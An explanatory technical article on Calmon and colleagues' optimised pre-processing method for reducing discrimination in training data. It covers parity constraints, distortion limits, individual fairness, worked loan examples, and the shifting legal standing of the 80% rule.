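# Reducing discrimination in training data with an optimised randomised mapping: the method of Calmon and colleagues

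## The problem and the idea of a randomised mapping

Optimised pre-processing is a method for reducing discrimination in a dataset before anyone trains a predictive model on it. In *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) proposed using a table of probabilities to randomly redraw the features and outcome of every record, while leaving its group membership unchanged. They compute the table by convex optimisation, a kind of minimisation problem that standard software can solve reliably. The method makes each outcome about equally frequent across groups and limits how much any one record may change.

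### Why a model repeats past inequality

A supervised learning algorithm receives past cases, each with some features and a known outcome called the label, and fits a rule that predicts the label from the features. Banks use such rules to score loan applicants, and employers use them to screen CVs. Indrė Žliobaitė, in *Data analysis discrimination* (2015), traced discrimination by such rules to the assumption, behind most data-mining methods, that historical data are correct and represent the population well. If loan officers turned down one group more often than its finances warranted, a model that accurately predicts their decisions will do so too.

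The main limitation of the obvious remedy, deleting the group from the data, is that other attributes can stand in for it. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, describes this "fairness through unawareness" as the still dominant paradigm and sets out its limitations. Take an invented example of 200 past loan applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The officers approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B, regardless of where applicants lived. But 80 of the A applicants live in the north of the city and 80 of the B applicants in the south. As a result, 54 of the 100 northerners were approved and 36 of the 100 southerners, so neighbourhood looks like a useful predictor once the group column is gone. A model that assigns those rates gives group A an average approval chance of 50.4% and group B one of 39.6%, which reduces the gap from 30 points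 to about 11. If the bank then approves everyone whose predicted chance is above one half, it approves all northerners and no southerners. That is 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 points, twice the original.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this discrimination by redundant encoding, because other variables carry the same information as the deleted one. Their example is a Facebook profile. Removing the fields for sex and "interested in" hardly hides a man's sexual orientation, because an informal study found that the stated preferences of his male friends predict it. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of color, works the same way. The encoding can do harm even if nobody knows it exists.

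How much deletion helps depends on the data. On records of criminal defendants, Calmon and colleagues found that dropping race reduced the difference between groups with almost no loss of accuracy, but much of the difference remained. On census income data, dropping gender reduced the difference considerably. They also note that deletion may conceal indirect discrimination, since the finished model contains no group variable to inspect.

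### What counts as discrimination

In law, disparate treatment is the explicit use of a protected attribute, such as race or gender, in a decision. Disparate impact occurs when a decision-maker relies on variables correlated with the attribute, rather than the attribute itself, and outcomes differ significantly between groups as a result. Disparate impact does not require intent. In the loan example, deleting the attribute removes the disparate treatment but leaves a disparate impact.

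Statistical parity is the condition that the favourable outcome is equally frequent in every group. When it holds exactly, a person's outcome reveals nothing about their group, so redundant encodings of group membership cannot make the favourable outcome more frequent in one group than another. Dwork and colleagues nevertheless consider parity inadequate by itself. A firm under audit can satisfy it by inviting enough minority candidates to interview without taking care to invite the best of them, so the strongest minority candidates still lose their chance.

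Dwork and colleagues propose an alternative, individual fairness, which is the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. They formalise this by having a classifier assign each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and requiring that the distance between two people's distributions never exceed the distance between the two people. The distance between people has to measure how similar they are for the task at hand. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the availability of such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

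Parity and individual fairness can also conflict. Suppose credit scores define similarity and nearly everyone in a small protected group has a low score. Parity requires that the group see the good loan offer as often as everyone else. Individual fairness then requires the same treatment for low scorers outside the group, so everyone ends up with the same odds whatever their score. Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness guarantees parity only when the two groups are close under the similarity measure.

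Calmon and colleagues aim mainly at parity and address individual fairness by limiting how much each record may change. This limit is weaker than Dwork's condition because it compares a record with its own replacement, not with another person's record. Other researchers ask for equal error rates across groups, or for calibration, meaning that in every group the outcome occurs for 30% of the people given a predicted risk of 30%. Those criteria describe a model's predictions, and Calmon and colleagues regard them as less relevant to a method that alters data.

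### Where to intervene, and what earlier data methods did

To reduce discrimination, an engineer can change the training data (pre-processing), the learning algorithm (in-processing) or the finished predictions (post-processing). Calmon and colleagues chose to change the data because any learning algorithm can then be used, and an organisation can build the change into the release of a dataset. A drawback is that pre-processing targets only the data. In the reports that NIPS published on *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), a reviewer pointed out that unfairness may come from data gathered in an unfair world, from an algorithm that adds bias of its own, or from discriminatory use of the output.

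Several ways of repairing data already existed. In 2012, Kamiran and Calders surveyed and extended their own techniques, which were suppressing the attribute, relabelling some records (or "massaging"), reweighing and resampling. In the loan example, relabelling would bring both groups to a 45% approval rate by turning 15 of group B's refusals into approvals and 15 of group A's approvals into refusals. Reweighing keeps every label but counts an approved B record as 1.5 records and an approved A record as 0.75, with matching weights for the refusals. Resampling has a similar effect, but duplicates some records and drops others. Sara Hajian and Josep Domingo-Ferrer edited individual records in 2013, and Salvatore Ruggieri in 2014 adapted t-closeness, a data privacy rule that keeps the mix of sensitive values in each released cluster close to the overall mix.

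All of this work tried to reduce discrimination while keeping the data usable. Calmon and colleagues thought it lacked a general optimisation problem in which a user could set that trade-off explicitly, and an explicit limit on changes to individual records. They also wanted to describe the problem in terms of probabilities, which would allow the use of tools from information theory. The closest earlier method, Learning Fair Representations (LFR) by Richard Zemel and colleagues, combined group fairness, individual fairness and utility, though less directly in the view of Calmon and colleagues.

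### The mapping as a table

In this method, D is the protected attribute, or a combination of several, such as race and gender. X stands for the other features used in the decision, and Y is the label, which is 0 or 1. The method turns each record (D, X, Y) into (D, X̂, Ŷ), where a hat marks the altered version and D is unchanged. D and X must each have a finite number of possible values, so a user has to sort a feature such as age into bands first.

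A randomised mapping, written p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y), gives the probability of each possible replacement for each possible record. For the loan example, it is a table with eight rows and four columns. The probabilities below are made up to show the table's form.

| Original record | Number of records | North, approved | North, refused | South, approved | South, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, north, approved | 48 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
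| A, north, refused | 32 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, south, approved | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A, south, refused | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, north, approved | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, north, refused | 14 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| B, south, approved | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, south, refused | 56 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The last row covers applicants in group B who live in the south and whom the bank refused. Each of these records stays as it is with probability 0.75, becomes a southern approval with probability 0.20, becomes a northern refusal with probability 0.05, and never becomes a northern approval. The probabilities in each row add up to 1. The computer makes a separate draw for each of the 56 records of this kind, so about 11 become southern approvals. Over the whole table, the expected approval rate is 45 in 100 for group A and 44 in 100 for group B.

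The 56 records are identical in the data, so a fixed rule would have to change all of them or none. A randomised mapping can change about a quarter of them. Using probabilities also makes the search for a good mapping a search over numbers between 0 and 1.

Real tables are larger. In *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017), the defendants' records have two races, two genders, three age bands, two degrees of charge, three bands of prior offences and a label for re-offending, so the table has 144 rows and 36 columns. For young African-American men who had re-offended, the most common result was no change. The second most common was a switch of the label to "did not re-offend", and the third was a move into the 25–45 age band.

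### Measuring the change to the whole dataset

The method also needs a measure of how far the altered data as a whole are from the original. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities to the other's. It is 0 for identical distributions, has no upper limit, and can change if the two distributions are swapped.

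Here is how the loan table changes the mix of features and labels, with the groups pooled:

| | North, approved | North, refused | South, approved | South, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27.0% | 23.0% | 18.0% | 32.0% |
| After | 22.4% | 29.0% | 22.1% | 26.5% |

The absolute differences are 4.6, 6.0, 4.1 and 5.5 percentage points. Half their sum is 10.1 points, so the total variation distance is 0.101. The KL divergence of the original from the altered distribution is about 0.021 with natural logarithms. Overall approvals fell only from 45% to 44.5%. Most of the change is in how approvals and refusals are spread across the two neighbourhoods. Comparing only the labels would miss this, which is why the method compares X and Y jointly.

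### A likeness to privacy research, and two versions of the paper

Calmon had worked on a problem with nearly the same mathematical form five years earlier. In *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, Calmon and Fawaz (2012) consider a user who sends data to a company in return for a service such as recommendations. The data are correlated with something the user wants to keep private, such as age group or salary, so the user sends a distorted version drawn from a table of conditional probabilities. The best table minimises the information the released data carry about the private variable while keeping the expected distortion under a fixed limit. Calmon and Fawaz proved that this is a convex problem. *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014) sets out the same optimisation.

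The privacy problem already contains much of the fairness method if the protected attribute replaces the private variable. Both use a random table, a distortion limit and a convex program. But the privacy problem limits the average distortion over all data, whereas the fairness method sets a limit for each kind of record. The fairness method also leaves the protected attribute visible and weakens only its link to the label. It minimises the change to the overall distribution while keeping that link under a limit. The two methods are strongly alike and have an author in common, but the 2017 conference paper cites neither privacy paper and does not claim that its method derives from them.

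The preprint of that year contains a similar result. Calmon and colleagues consider someone guessing a person's group from the label alone. If the best guess from the label is right more than 1 + ε times as often as a blind guess, then whatever common target is chosen, at least one group's label rates must differ from it by a relative amount greater than ε. In the loan example, a blind guess is right half the time. Guessing A for every approval and B for every refusal is right 65% of the time before the mapping and 50.5% after it, so the ratio to the blind guess falls from 1.3 to 1.01.

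That preprint, from April 2017, has four authors, all then at IBM. The version at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in December added Bhanukiran Vinzamuri. Both versions use the same framework, but their experiments differ, so their numerical results are not directly comparable. The April version protects race and gender together, measures the overall change in the defendants' data by KL divergence, and examines closely which records the mapping alters. The December version protects one binary attribute at a time in its main experiments, race for the defendants and gender for the income data. It uses total variation distance, and trains classifiers on the result to compare them with LFR. *Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2018) is a journal version.

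### The three demands

In a short summary that accompanies their software, Calmon and colleagues state three requirements for the mapping. On average, people in different groups should have a similar chance of a favourable decision. No combination of features should change by more than a small amount. The altered data as a whole should remain statistically similar to the original, so that a model can still learn its task from them. The user sets limits on the difference between groups and on the change to each kind of record. Among the mappings that respect those limits, the optimisation selects one that changes the overall distribution least.

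## Making label rates similar across groups

Calmon and colleagues require only approximate statistical parity. The user sets the group tolerance ε, which is the largest relative difference in label rates that the mapping may leave between groups. If ε is 0, parity must be exact.

### Two forms of the constraint

Write p(ŷ | d) for the share of group d that has label ŷ after the mapping. In the target form of the constraint, the user picks a target share p_T(ŷ) for each label, and every group has to come close to it:

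|p(ŷ | d) / p_T(ŷ) − 1| ≤ ε, for every group d and both labels.

The pairwise form needs no target, because it compares the groups with each other:

|p(ŷ | d₁) / p(ŷ | d₂) − 1| ≤ ε, for every ordered pair of groups and both labels.

With k groups, the target form has 2k constraints and the pairwise form has 2k(k − 1). Both forms have four constraints when there are two groups, but with ten groups the target form has 20 and the pairwise form has 180. The tolerance can differ between groups and between labels, though the 2017 experiments use a single value throughout.

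Both forms measure distance by |p/q − 1|, the relative difference between two rates. In the loan example, the bank originally approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so the pairwise measure is 60/30 − 1 = 1 for approvals and 70/40 − 1 = 0.75 for refusals. The made-up mapping brings the approval rates to 45% and 44%, and the two measures fall to 0.023 and 0.018. Earlier research on finding discrimination in databases used similar ratios, called "lift", and Calmon and colleagues note that their two forms generalise several versions of it.

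### How the ratio treats rare outcomes

The constraint covers refusals as well as approvals, so it does not matter which label counts as favourable. That is convenient for the defendants' data, where a label of 1 means that someone re-offended. It also makes the constraint stricter than it looks. If t is the target approval rate and p a group's approval rate, the conditions for the two labels together amount to

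|p − t| ≤ ε × min(t, 1 − t).

The rarer label therefore limits how far a group's rate may deviate from the target. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 4.5 percentage points for a target of 45%, but only 0.5 points for a target of 5% or 95%.

Suppose a bank approves 1.0% of one group and 1.3% of another. The measure is 0.3, so the rates violate a pairwise tolerance of 0.25, although the gap is only 3 people in a thousand. Approval rates of 40% and 50% satisfy the same tolerance with a gap of 100 in a thousand. If each group has 1,000 members, the violation comes from 10 approvals in one group and 13 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Calmon and colleagues warn that the measure may be unnecessarily restrictive when the rate in the denominator is low, and one of their paper's conference reviewers called it poorly motivated for a similar reason.

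An alternative is the difference p − q, which Zemel and colleagues used to evaluate LFR. It has the opposite weakness. A tolerance of five percentage points would accept approval rates of 1% and 5%, even though one group is approved five times as often. For scarce goods such as places at a selective school, the ratio may better describe unequal chances.

### The link to the 80% rule

Calmon and colleagues took the ratio from the 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, used in US employment practice. Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer hires 50% of male applicants, hiring fewer than 40% of female applicants would count as evidence of adverse impact.

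The tolerance ε that guarantees that the lowest rate is at least 80% of the highest depends on the form of the constraint. In the pairwise form, the highest rate can be at most 1 + ε times the lowest, so the ratio of lowest to highest is at least 1/(1 + ε), which equals 0.8 when ε is 0.25. In the target form, rates can range from (1 − ε)t to (1 + ε)t, so the ratio is at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which equals 0.8 when ε is 1/9, or about 0.11.

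| Group tolerance ε | Lowest possible ratio, pairwise form | Lowest possible ratio, target form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The same ε therefore allows different gaps between groups in different experiments. The December 2017 experiments used the pairwise form with tolerances of 0.05 and 0.1, which keep the ratio well above 80%. The April experiment on income data used the target form with a tolerance of 0.15, which does not guarantee a ratio of at least 80%.

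These tolerances are sufficient to meet the 80% rule but not always necessary, since the rule applies only to the favourable outcome. Approval rates of 90% and 80% pass the rule with a ratio of 0.89, but they fail the pairwise constraint at ε = 0.25 because one refusal rate (20%) is twice the other (10%). To apply only the 80% rule, a user can set a tolerance of 0.25 for approvals and leave refusals unconstrained.

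### The legal standing of the rule

The 80% rule is part of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which usually means a formal study of whether it measures what the job requires. According to National Law Review (2026), the definition of a selection procedure is broad enough to cover AI screening tools. The rule concerns employment, so researchers use it in lending or criminal justice only as a convention.

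A ratio below 80% does not decide a lawsuit under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, summarises the three steps the law prescribes. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

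The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since 2025. That April, President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December, the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law that covers recipients of federal funds.

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional but noted that they were still in effect. It objected that they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions by race. It reads Title VII as prohibiting only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Office also regards race-neutral steps as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance, an argument that would count against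 adjusting training labels by group. Former leaders of the enforcement agencies disagree with the opinion and, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, criticised it for relying heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

Several agencies have acted on the new policy:

- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring, effective July 31, 2026. It kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related.
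- The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, on the grounds that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to decide by race, as described in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- The EEOC plans to rescind its own version of the Guidelines. Its agenda, as summarised by the National Law Review, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC has sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

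None of this repeals Title VII, which has contained disparate-impact provisions since Congress amended it in 1991. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that those provisions still protect workers from unfair AI screening. But anyone who now sets ε to meet the 80% rule is relying on a threshold that the federal government is abandoning.

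### Several protected attributes at once

If D consists of race and gender, the user can apply the constraint to every combination of the two (joint control) or to race and gender separately. Separate control can miss large differences between combinations. For example, a bank might approve 60% of white men and Black women but only 30% of white women and Black men. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is still 45% for each race and each gender.

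Joint control rules this out. It also implies separate control at the same tolerance, because the rate for each race is an average over its men and women. Calmon and colleagues chose joint control because it is stricter, although they note that legal definitions tend to take one attribute at a time. However, each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and makes them smaller, and the label rate in a very small group is unreliable.

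In the April 2017 experiment on defendants, the method controlled race and gender jointly, in the pairwise form with ε = 0.1. The share of each group with the label "re-offended" changed as follows:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| Caucasian men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Caucasian women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The final rate for men is 1.10 times the rate for Caucasian women, the highest ratio the tolerance allows. The optimisation therefore lowered the men's rates only as far as the tolerance required. It could also have narrowed the gap by raising the women's rates, but Calmon and colleagues had set a very high penalty for changing anyone's label from "did not re-offend" to "re-offended".

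### Comparing like with like

A difference in overall rates can be misleading. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two departments. 80 of the men and 20 of the women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second. The first department admits 60% of its male applicants and 65% of its female applicants, and the second admits 20% and 25%. Each department slightly favours women, but the university as a whole admits 52% of the men and 33% of the women. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Requiring similar overall rates would push towards admitting even more women or fewer men within the departments.

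To avoid this, the user can condition on a further variable B, here the department, and apply the constraint within each of its values:

|p(ŷ | d, b) / p_T(ŷ | b) − 1| ≤ ε, for every group d, segment b and both labels.

The pairwise form works the same way. In the university example, the data already satisfy it at ε = 0.25 within each department, so no change is needed. Calmon and colleagues also mention education as a possible B when the label is income. They note that each segment must be large enough for reliable statistics, and they leave the conditional version to future work.

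It is difficult to decide which variables are legitimate to condition on. In the city of the loan example, 80% of group A lives in the north and 80% of group B in the south. If a bank approves 60% of northerners and 30% of southerners whatever their group, it approves 54% of group A and 36% of group B overall. Redlining produces this pattern, but an analysis that conditioned on neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because both groups have the same approval rate within each neighbourhood. The mathematics is the same for departments and neighbourhoods, so we have to choose between them by judging how the variable arose.

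### Choosing the target

For the target form, Calmon and colleagues used the overall label rate in the original data as the target. They acknowledge that this may perpetuate the bias in those data. In the loan example, the overall approval rate is 45%. If both groups' finances warranted a 60% approval rate, this target corrects only half of the injustice to group B and takes approvals away from people in group A who deserved them.

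The overall rate also depends on group sizes. If group B made up 90% of applicants, the target would be 33%. In 2011, Indrė Žliobaitė, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a target that gives each group equal weight, which would be 45% whatever their sizes. But this target is still an average of past decisions, so it is too low if the officers were too strict with one group. Calmon and colleagues regard the choice of a fairer target as largely an open question, and recommend consulting domain experts and the people affected.

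The problem remains with the pairwise form, which only requires the groups' rates to be close to each other. The rest of the optimisation determines what those rates are. Since the method keeps the altered data similar to the original, they tend to be near the historical average. In the defendants' data, the penalty for adding "re-offended" labels lowered them towards the lowest group's rate instead.

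### What the label reveals about the group

The April preprint contains a short proof that a small tolerance leaves little advantage in guessing a person's group from the label. Let p(d) be the share of people in group d. Someone who knows nothing about a person does best to name the largest group, and is right with probability max_d p(d). Someone who sees the label y does best to name the group for which p(y | d) p(d) is largest, and is right with probability

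Σ_y max_d p(y | d) p(d).

The target form guarantees that p(y | d) ≤ (1 + ε) p_T(y) for every group. The sum is therefore at most

(1 + ε) Σ_y p_T(y) max_d p(d) = (1 + ε) max_d p(d),

because the target shares add up to 1. Seeing the label thus improves the chance of a correct guess by a factor of at most 1 + ε. The pairwise form gives the same bound, since any one group's rates can serve as the target.

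In the original loan data, each group's approval rate differs from the 45% target by a third, so the bound is 1.33, just above the actual factor of 1.3.

Calmon and colleagues suggest using the result to detect discrimination, which may be present if an algorithm can guess the group from the label. But approval rates can differ between groups even when the label doesn't improve the guess. Suppose group A makes up 90% of applicants, and the bank again approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The best guess is A whether or not the applicant was approved, even though group A's approval rate is twice group B's.

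The bound also applies only to the label, so other features can still indicate a person's group. In the made-up loan example, someone who guesses group A for every northerner and group B for every southerner is still right about 79% of the time after the mapping.

### Criteria that the constraint leaves out

The constraint does not require equal error rates or calibration, which Calmon and colleagues regard as criteria for models rather than data. A reviewer asked them to discuss calibration explicitly, and suspected that the method might be incompatible with it. For example, a model that reproduced the altered label rates in the defendants' data would give African-American men an average risk of 40.4%, although 59.3% of them re-offended according to the original records. For Caucasian women, the predicted and recorded rates would both be 36.7%. Judged by those records, the model would understate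 the men's risk but not the women's. Whether that is a fault depends on how far one trusts the records, which may reflect unequal policing.

Counterfactual fairness is a causal definition of fairness that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Under this definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Checking this requires a model of how group membership influences the other variables, whereas the group constraint uses only observed frequencies. The same frequencies can arise from different causes, some of which the dataset may not record. Calmon and colleagues accept that the available data limit their measures, and leave causality to future work.

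## Limiting how far each record may change

A mapping that equalises label rates could still turn a strong loan application into a weak one. To prevent this, Calmon and colleagues ask the user for two further inputs. The distortion function δ gives the cost of replacing one combination of features and label by another. Keeping a record as it is costs nothing. The distortion budget c is the highest expected cost allowed for a given kind of record:

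Σ p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y) × δ((x, y), (x̂, ŷ)) ≤ c(d, x, y), for every combination of d, x and y.

The sum covers all possible replacements for a record, which make up one row of the table. Suppose in the loan example that changing the label counts as a distortion of 1, changing the neighbourhood as 2, and changing both as 3. For a refused southerner from group B, the expected distortion is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. No other row has an expected distortion above 0.25, so the whole table stays within a limit of 0.3.

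Without this constraint, one optimal but useless solution would be to replace every record with a random draw from the pooled original data, whatever the record was. All groups would then have the same label rates and the overall distribution would not change. But an approved northerner from group A would keep that record with a probability of only 27%, and would become a refused southerner with a probability of 32%.

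### Why the limit applies to each kind of record

The earlier privacy method limited the average distortion over all the data. In the loan table, that average is 0.173 per record. If this were the only limit, the mapping could turn all six approved northerners in group B into refused southerners, because this adds only 6 × 3 / 200 = 0.09 to the average. Rare kinds of record are the most exposed, since changing them hardly affects the average. With a limit of 0.3 for each row, each of the six has at most a 0.1 probability of being changed in this way.

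The row-by-row limit also holds regardless of how common each kind of record is. The label rates and the overall distribution have to be estimated from a sample, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantees on them. The distortion limit depends only on the table and the costs, so these errors do not affect it. (For new people, whose labels are unknown, the limit becomes a weighted average of the budgets for the two labels.)

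### Zero budgets, prohibitive costs and probability limits

A distortion limit of zero rules out every replacement whose distortion is above zero. For example, a bank could use this limit to keep the records of all approved applicants in group B unchanged. To rule out only certain replacements, the user can assign them infinite distortion, and the mapping can still make other changes within the limit.

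The user can also sort replacements into acceptable ones, with a cost of 0, and unwanted ones, with a cost of 1. The expected cost is then simply the probability of an unwanted change:

Pr(unwanted change | d, x, y) ≤ c(d, x, y).

Several limits of this kind can apply at once. Calmon and colleagues limited the expected distortion in the defendants' data and the probability of certain distortions in the income data.

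### The costs for the defendants' data

The defendants' records come from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica published them in an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of re-offending, and researchers usually call the dataset COMPAS as well. Calmon and colleagues set these costs:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Age: to an adjacent band | 1 |
| Age: from under 25 to over 45, or the reverse | 10,000 |
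| Prior offences: to an adjacent band | 1 |
| Prior offences: from none to more than three, or the reverse | 10,000 |
| Charge: between felony and misdemeanor | 2 |
| Label: from "re-offended" to "did not re-offend" | 2 |
| Label: from "did not re-offend" to "re-offended" | 10,000 |

A record's total penalty is the sum of the squared penalties for changes to its features. Moving a defendant up one age band and changing the charge therefore gives a total of 1² + 2² = 5. The description covers only the features, so it is unclear whether the label's penalty is squared too.

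In the December 2017 version, the limit on expected distortion is 0.4 for African-American defendants and 0.3 for Caucasian defendants. If removing a "re-offended" label counts as a distortion of 2, the mapping can remove it with a probability of up to 20% for the first group and 15% for the second. The limit therefore depends on race, and it allows more change in the group with the higher recorded rate of re-offending.

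The April version states the same costs, with one budget for everyone, but its experiment probably used a lower cost than the text gives. With a budget of 0.5 and a cost of 2, the mapping could remove at most a quarter of the "re-offended" labels in any group. The rate for African-American men could fall only from 59.3% to 44.5%, but Calmon and colleagues report 40.4%. A cost of 1 would fit this figure and would also explain why, with a budget of 0.25, they found no solution for tolerances below about 0.2.

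Calmon and colleagues heavily penalised changing a label to "re-offended", for the sake of individual fairness, because the new label would record an offence that is not in the data. They did not protect prior offences in the same way. Moving a defendant from no prior offences to the band of one to three carries a penalty of only 1, so the budget allows it with a probability of up to 40% for an African-American defendant. A user who objects to this can set an infinite penalty for any increase in prior offences.

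### The limits for the income data

The second dataset, known as Adult, comes from the US census. The features are age in decades and education in years, and the label says whether income is high or low. In the December version, the limits are the same for every record:

| Change | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| Income falls, age stays the same, education stays the same or rises by one year | 0.1 |
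| Age changes by one decade, education stays the same or rises by one year, income may change either way | 0.05 |
| Age changes by more than a decade, or education falls, or education rises by more than one year | 0 |

The limits on individual records allow any other change. For example, the mapping can raise income labels with any frequency if age stays the same and education rises by no more than a year. Only the group constraint and the aim of preserving the overall distribution limit how often it does so.

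The April version expressed nearly the same rules by assigning changes penalties of 1, 2 and 3, and limiting the probability that the penalty exceeds 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9. Those limits are cumulative, so the total probability of penalised changes is at most 0.1. The December wording limits each kind of change separately, which allows a total of 0.15.

Calmon and colleagues chose all these values to demonstrate the method. They considered the values reasonable, said that practitioners could adjust them, and stressed that they had not chosen them to improve the results.

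### Is this individual fairness?

Unlike the condition of Dwork and colleagues, the distortion constraint does not compare one person with another. The choice of δ determines whether it still keeps similar people close together.

Suppose δ is a metric. It then has to be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that going directly from one record to another never costs more than going through a third. Let r and s be two people's records, with replacements r̂ and ŝ. Applying the triangle inequality twice gives

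δ(r̂, ŝ) ≤ δ(r̂, r) + δ(r, s) + δ(s, ŝ).

If both records have a budget of c, the first and last terms are each at most c in expectation. Therefore

E[δ(r̂, ŝ)] ≤ δ(r, s) + 2c.

By the same reasoning, the expected distance cannot shrink by more than 2c. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, call a transformation individually fair if it nearly preserves the distances between people. If δ is a metric, the method meets this definition on average, to within 2c.

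The distortion measure in the loan example is a metric. Two refused southerners from group B start at a distance of 0, so the expected distance between their replacements is at most 0.6. If the replacements are drawn separately, the expected distance is 0.51, and there is a 32% chance that exactly one of the two is approved. Dwork's condition allows this because both people face the same probabilities, though the one whose label stays "refused" may still find the result hard to accept.

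Neither of the published functions is a metric. On the defendants' data, the penalty for adding a "re-offended" label is far larger than for removing one. The triangle inequality also fails, since moving from the youngest to the oldest age band in two steps has a total penalty of 2, while the direct jump has a penalty of at least 10,000. The bound above can therefore fail badly. Suppose two identical African-American defendants are aged 25–45, and the mapping moves each to the youngest band with probability 0.2 and to the oldest with probability 0.2. Each has an expected penalty of 0.4, exactly the limit. There is an 8% chance that they end up in opposite bands, so the expected distance between them is at least 800, while the bound gives 0.8.

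The asymmetry of δ is justified because wrongly recording an offence is worse than wrongly removing one. The distance used by Dwork and colleagues must be symmetric, though it does not strictly need to satisfy the triangle inequality. It measures how alike two people are, whereas δ measures how objectionable a replacement is, so one function may not serve both purposes well.

#### People in different groups

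The mapping also treats otherwise identical people differently if they belong to different groups. In the loan table, a refused southerner from group B has a 20% chance of having the refusal changed to an approval, while one from group A has no chance. If group membership is irrelevant to creditworthiness, the distance between these two applicants is 0 and Dwork's condition requires equal chances.

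Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that this conflict is general. If a model's predictions differ between groups, a correction that makes them independent of group must depend on group. Two people with the same features and prediction then get different results. Their argument concerns corrections to finished predictions, but they say similar conflicts arise at other stages and under relaxed constraints. Only giving everyone the same chances avoids the conflict, and that makes the decision useless.

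The distortion budget limits the difference in treatment. In the defendants' data, every change has a distortion of at least 1, so a record changes with a probability of at most 0.4 for African-American defendants and 0.3 for Caucasian defendants. Two defendants who differ only in race therefore keep their common record with probabilities of at least 0.6 and 0.7, so the total variation distance between their two distributions is at most 0.4. Dwork's condition would require this distance to be 0 if race has no bearing on similarity. The income data has no comparable guarantee, because some changes have zero distortion.

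#### What a trained model does with the records

A limit on changes to the data does not ensure that a model treats similar people alike, since a lender's cut-off can fall between two records that are nearly identical under δ. Unlike closeness under δ, Dwork's condition still holds after any further processing of the output.

A person can also be affected by changes to other people's records. In the April experiment, the recorded rate of re-offending rose among middle-aged Caucasian men with one to three prior offences, even though the mapping was almost entirely prevented from adding "re-offended" labels. The rate rose because the mapping changed other features, for example by moving young men who had re-offended into the middle age band. A model trained on these data could predict a higher risk for a middle-aged man even if his own record never changed.

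One reviewer of Calmon and colleagues' paper saw no evidence that the method ensures individual fairness and asked for a comparison with LFR on this point. The published experiments with classifiers measure discrimination between groups and accuracy, so they do not show whether the method treats individuals fairly. Calmon and colleagues write in one place that the constraint ensures "a degree of individual fairness", which it does, and in another that their method explicitly maintains individual fairness through the design of δ, which is a stronger claim than the constraint supports.

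### Rare but large changes

Another reviewer objected that a limit on the expected distortion still allows extreme changes for a few people. Someone well suited for a loan could, with a small probability, have their features changed drastically.

Markov's inequality shows how low it has to be. For a cost that is never negative, the probability that it reaches some value t is at most its expected value divided by t:

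Pr(δ ≥ t) ≤ c / t.

With a cost of 10,000 and a budget of 0.4, the probability of such a change is at most 4 in 100,000. The December version used 7,214 defendants' records, so a single run would change fewer than one of them in this way on average. The limit is lower for jumps of two age bands, because the cost is squared.

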